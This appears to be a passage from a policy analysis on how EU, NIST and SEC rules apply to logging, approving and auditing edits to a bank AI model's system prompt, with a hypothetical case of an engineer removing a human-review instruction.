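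Article 17 requires providers to have a quality management system, including procedures for managing modifications. The bank would mostly meet this duty by following the governance rules for financial firms, which are stricter about changes than the AI Act. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act, in force for banks since January 2025, requires them to record, test, assess and approve changes to their computer systems. This seems to cover prompts in a live service, although the law does not name them. A European bank may therefore have a clearer duty to control prompt edits than a company that sells recruitment software.

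Compliance is harder when a company builds a high-risk system on another company's model. For *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment*, Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues (2026) worked with the Italian bank Intesa Sanpaolo on a checklist for recruitment systems of this kind. They note that the company building the system is responsible for its final compliance, even though it depends on the model's maker for much of the technical information.

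Makers of general-purpose models can choose whether to sign the EU's Code of Practice, published in 2025. Signatories keep documentation of each model up to date and retain old versions for ten years. Those that make the most capable models also report on severe risks, and update the report if a change undermines their case that the risks are acceptable. Removing a safeguard from a prompt might require such an update, but the Code does not require a log of every prompt edit. xAI signed the Code's safety chapter, but xAI's framework still has no rule on who may edit a prompt.

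### NIST: controls on the change itself

In NIST's SP 800-53, the configuration control CM-3 requires an organisation to decide which types of change it will control, review each proposed change, approve or reject it, and record the decision. CM-5 limits who can make changes. An optional addition to CM-5, dual authorisation, blocks a change until two people have authorised it. An approval gate for prompts would satisfy this addition, but it is not in any of NIST's three standard sets of controls, so an organisation would have to choose to add it.

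Two other NIST controls concern evidence. AU-9 protects logs against unauthorised access, changes and deletion. At the high level, it also calls for cryptographic protection and a copy on a separate system. AU-10, which NIST includes only at the high level, requires evidence, such as a digital signature on an approval, strong enough that a person cannot credibly deny an action.

NIST is writing AI versions of the catalogue, called overlays. In a draft outline, NIST (2026) proposed including CM-3, CM-5 and CM-6, which covers configuration settings. AU-9 and AU-10 are missing from the list, which NIST describes as incomplete. Leaving out AU-9 makes little difference because the outline assumes that organisations already have the moderate controls, which include AU-9 but not AU-10. An organisation that followed the outline as it stands could therefore have a protected log showing that Priya's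 account approved a prompt, but no signature to prove that Priya approved it herself.

The outline covers predictive AI, such as maintenance forecasts and the screening of job applicants. A later volume will cover chatbots. NIST planned to publish the first drafts for public comment by June 2026, but the project's page, *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems* (2026), still offered the January outline when NIST updated it on 20 October. The update gave the project its new name, following an executive order that replaced "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in government usage. The page lists configuration settings among the components that the overlays will address. The overlays will be optional, and organisations can adopt any part of them.

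### Why the SEC accepted an audit trail

The SEC's first rules for electronic records, written in 1997, required write-once storage. Its *Electronic Recordkeeping Requirements for Broker-Dealers* (2022) explains an alternative added that year. A firm may now keep records on a system that allows changes if the system can recreate the original of any record that someone modifies or deletes. The system must keep a time-stamped trail of every modification and deletion, including the identity of the person responsible if there is one.

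The SEC began to accept an audit trail in place of write-once storage largely because hardly anyone used the write-once copies. Firms ran their business on live databases and copied records to write-once storage only to satisfy the rule. Even SEC staff usually asked for records from the live systems, because those were easier to search. With an audit trail, firms could protect the records they used and stop paying for a second system.

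The SEC rejected some firms' request for a looser rule like the US futures regulator's, which requires "appropriate systems and controls". It did so because an examiner can't easily test whether controls are appropriate, but can pick a modified record and ask the firm to produce the original. A bank could make its own policy on prompts testable in the same way. Instead of "We manage prompts responsibly", which can't be tested, the bank could write "We can produce the exact prompt that was live at any given minute in the past three years", which a colleague could check in an afternoon.

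The SEC expected the audit trail to protect records as well as write-once storage does. This seems optimistic, because an audit trail is only as reliable as the controls on it, and the rule does not prescribe hashes or outside witnesses. The SEC mentioned one situation in which its staff asked for the write-once copy, which was when they suspected that someone had altered a record. A firm that chooses the audit trail no longer has that copy. A firm can use the audit trail for some records and write-once storage for others, as *Exchange Act Rule 17a-4 Amendments* (2022), from FINRA, the industry's self-regulatory body, also notes. The SEC gave emails as an example of records that may suit write-once storage.

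Either an executive with access to the records or an outside company must promise in writing to supply them to regulators on request. If a cloud company stores the records, it must promise not to obstruct an inspection.

The audit-trail requirement applies only to records that the SEC's rules already require, and those rules do not list system prompts. Firms must keep messages to customers about their business for three years. They must keep trading records and some others for six years, the first two "in an easily accessible place", according to the rule's text on FindLaw. A broker-dealer could therefore have to keep a tamper-evident record of everything its chatbot wrote, but have no clear duty to keep the instructions that produced it. A regulator might argue that a prompt is an internal communication about the business. That argument depends on the phrase "business as such", which the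 SEC planned to clarify or remove in a proposal due in October 2026, according to ThinkAdvisor's *Will the SEC Scrap This Vague Texting Rule?* (2026).

### One edit and three investigations

Suppose it is 2028 and all these rules apply. The bank's assistant handles ordinary loans in Europe and margin loans, which customers use to buy securities, at the bank's US brokerage arm. On 9 April, an engineer deletes, without approval, the instruction to send rejections to staff. Tom notices the deletion on 15 April and restores the instruction. A customer whom the assistant rejected on 11 April complains in November.

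In Europe, the bank may have deleted the automatic logs, because the six-month minimum for keeping them ended in October. If the bank kept them, an investigator can prove that the assistant rejected the customer, and perhaps infer from other rejections that something changed on 9 April. But Article 12 doesn't clearly require the logs to show the prompt or who edited it. The technical documentation will still exist and should describe the human check, so the investigator can show that the system departed from its approved design. The customer can ask the bank to explain the assistant's role in the decision, but has no right under the AI Act to see the logs.

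If the bank follows NIST's moderate controls and counts prompts among the changes it controls, it has a record of every approved edit and none is dated 9 April. That gap, together with the changed behaviour, is good evidence that someone bypassed the procedure. The list of people with permission to edit narrows the search, and a protected audit log should identify the account. Without AU-10, the engineer can still claim that someone else was using it. Dual authorisation would have blocked the edit. If the bank doesn't count prompts among the changes it controls, NIST's change controls don't help.

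The investigator can prove what the assistant wrote to a margin customer in the US, because the brokerage arm has to keep the messages for three years in a form that exposes changes. But the investigator can't tell from the messages whether anyone had edited the prompt.

The bank could connect the two kinds of log by adding the 32-byte hash of the live serving configuration to every logged answer and storing the configuration under that hash. An investigator could then trace the rejection on 11 April to the prompt that produced it, and then to the missing approval. None of the three regimes clearly requires this link.

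### Whether small edits deserve a record

Firms have long complained that record-keeping rules cost more than they are worth. In December 2021 the securities industry's trade association, SIFMA, told the SEC that it might not always be possible to reproduce every version of a record that had changed several times. The SEC agreed to drop drafts and interim versions from the audit-trail requirement, so a firm that updates its list of trades all day needs a trail only for the final daily record. SIFMA also complains, in *Data Supporting the Modernization of the Communications Retention Requirements*, about the work of storing, reviewing and producing "vast quantities of low-value data". Corso (2026), in *SEC Eyes Updates To Recordkeeping Rules For Advisers*, reports that the SEC told the White House in November that it may soon propose lighter rules for investment advisers.

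For prompts, the complaint about storage is weak. If the bank edited a 20,000-word prompt 20 times a day and kept a full copy each time, the copies would take up less than 1 GB a year. The complaint about review is much stronger, because at ten minutes per edit a second reader would spend about 1,200 hours a year, or two-thirds of a full-time job, mostly checking corrections to spelling and opening hours.

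The SEC's treatment of drafts suggests that the bank need not keep wordings that staff only experimented with, but that a version that answered even one customer was not a draft. The bank could log every live version automatically and require a second person only for some edits. NIST's CM-3 permits this because the organisation chooses which changes to control.

Choosing which edits can skip review is difficult. Length is a poor guide, because even a two-sentence edit, like Anthropic's limits on Claude Code's answers, can make a model perform worse. The bank could sort edits by the part of the prompt they change. Opening hours and branch addresses could go in a separate block that one person may edit, with software checking that the new text contains only a time or an address. Changes to instructions on refunds, loans and human review would always need review by a second person.
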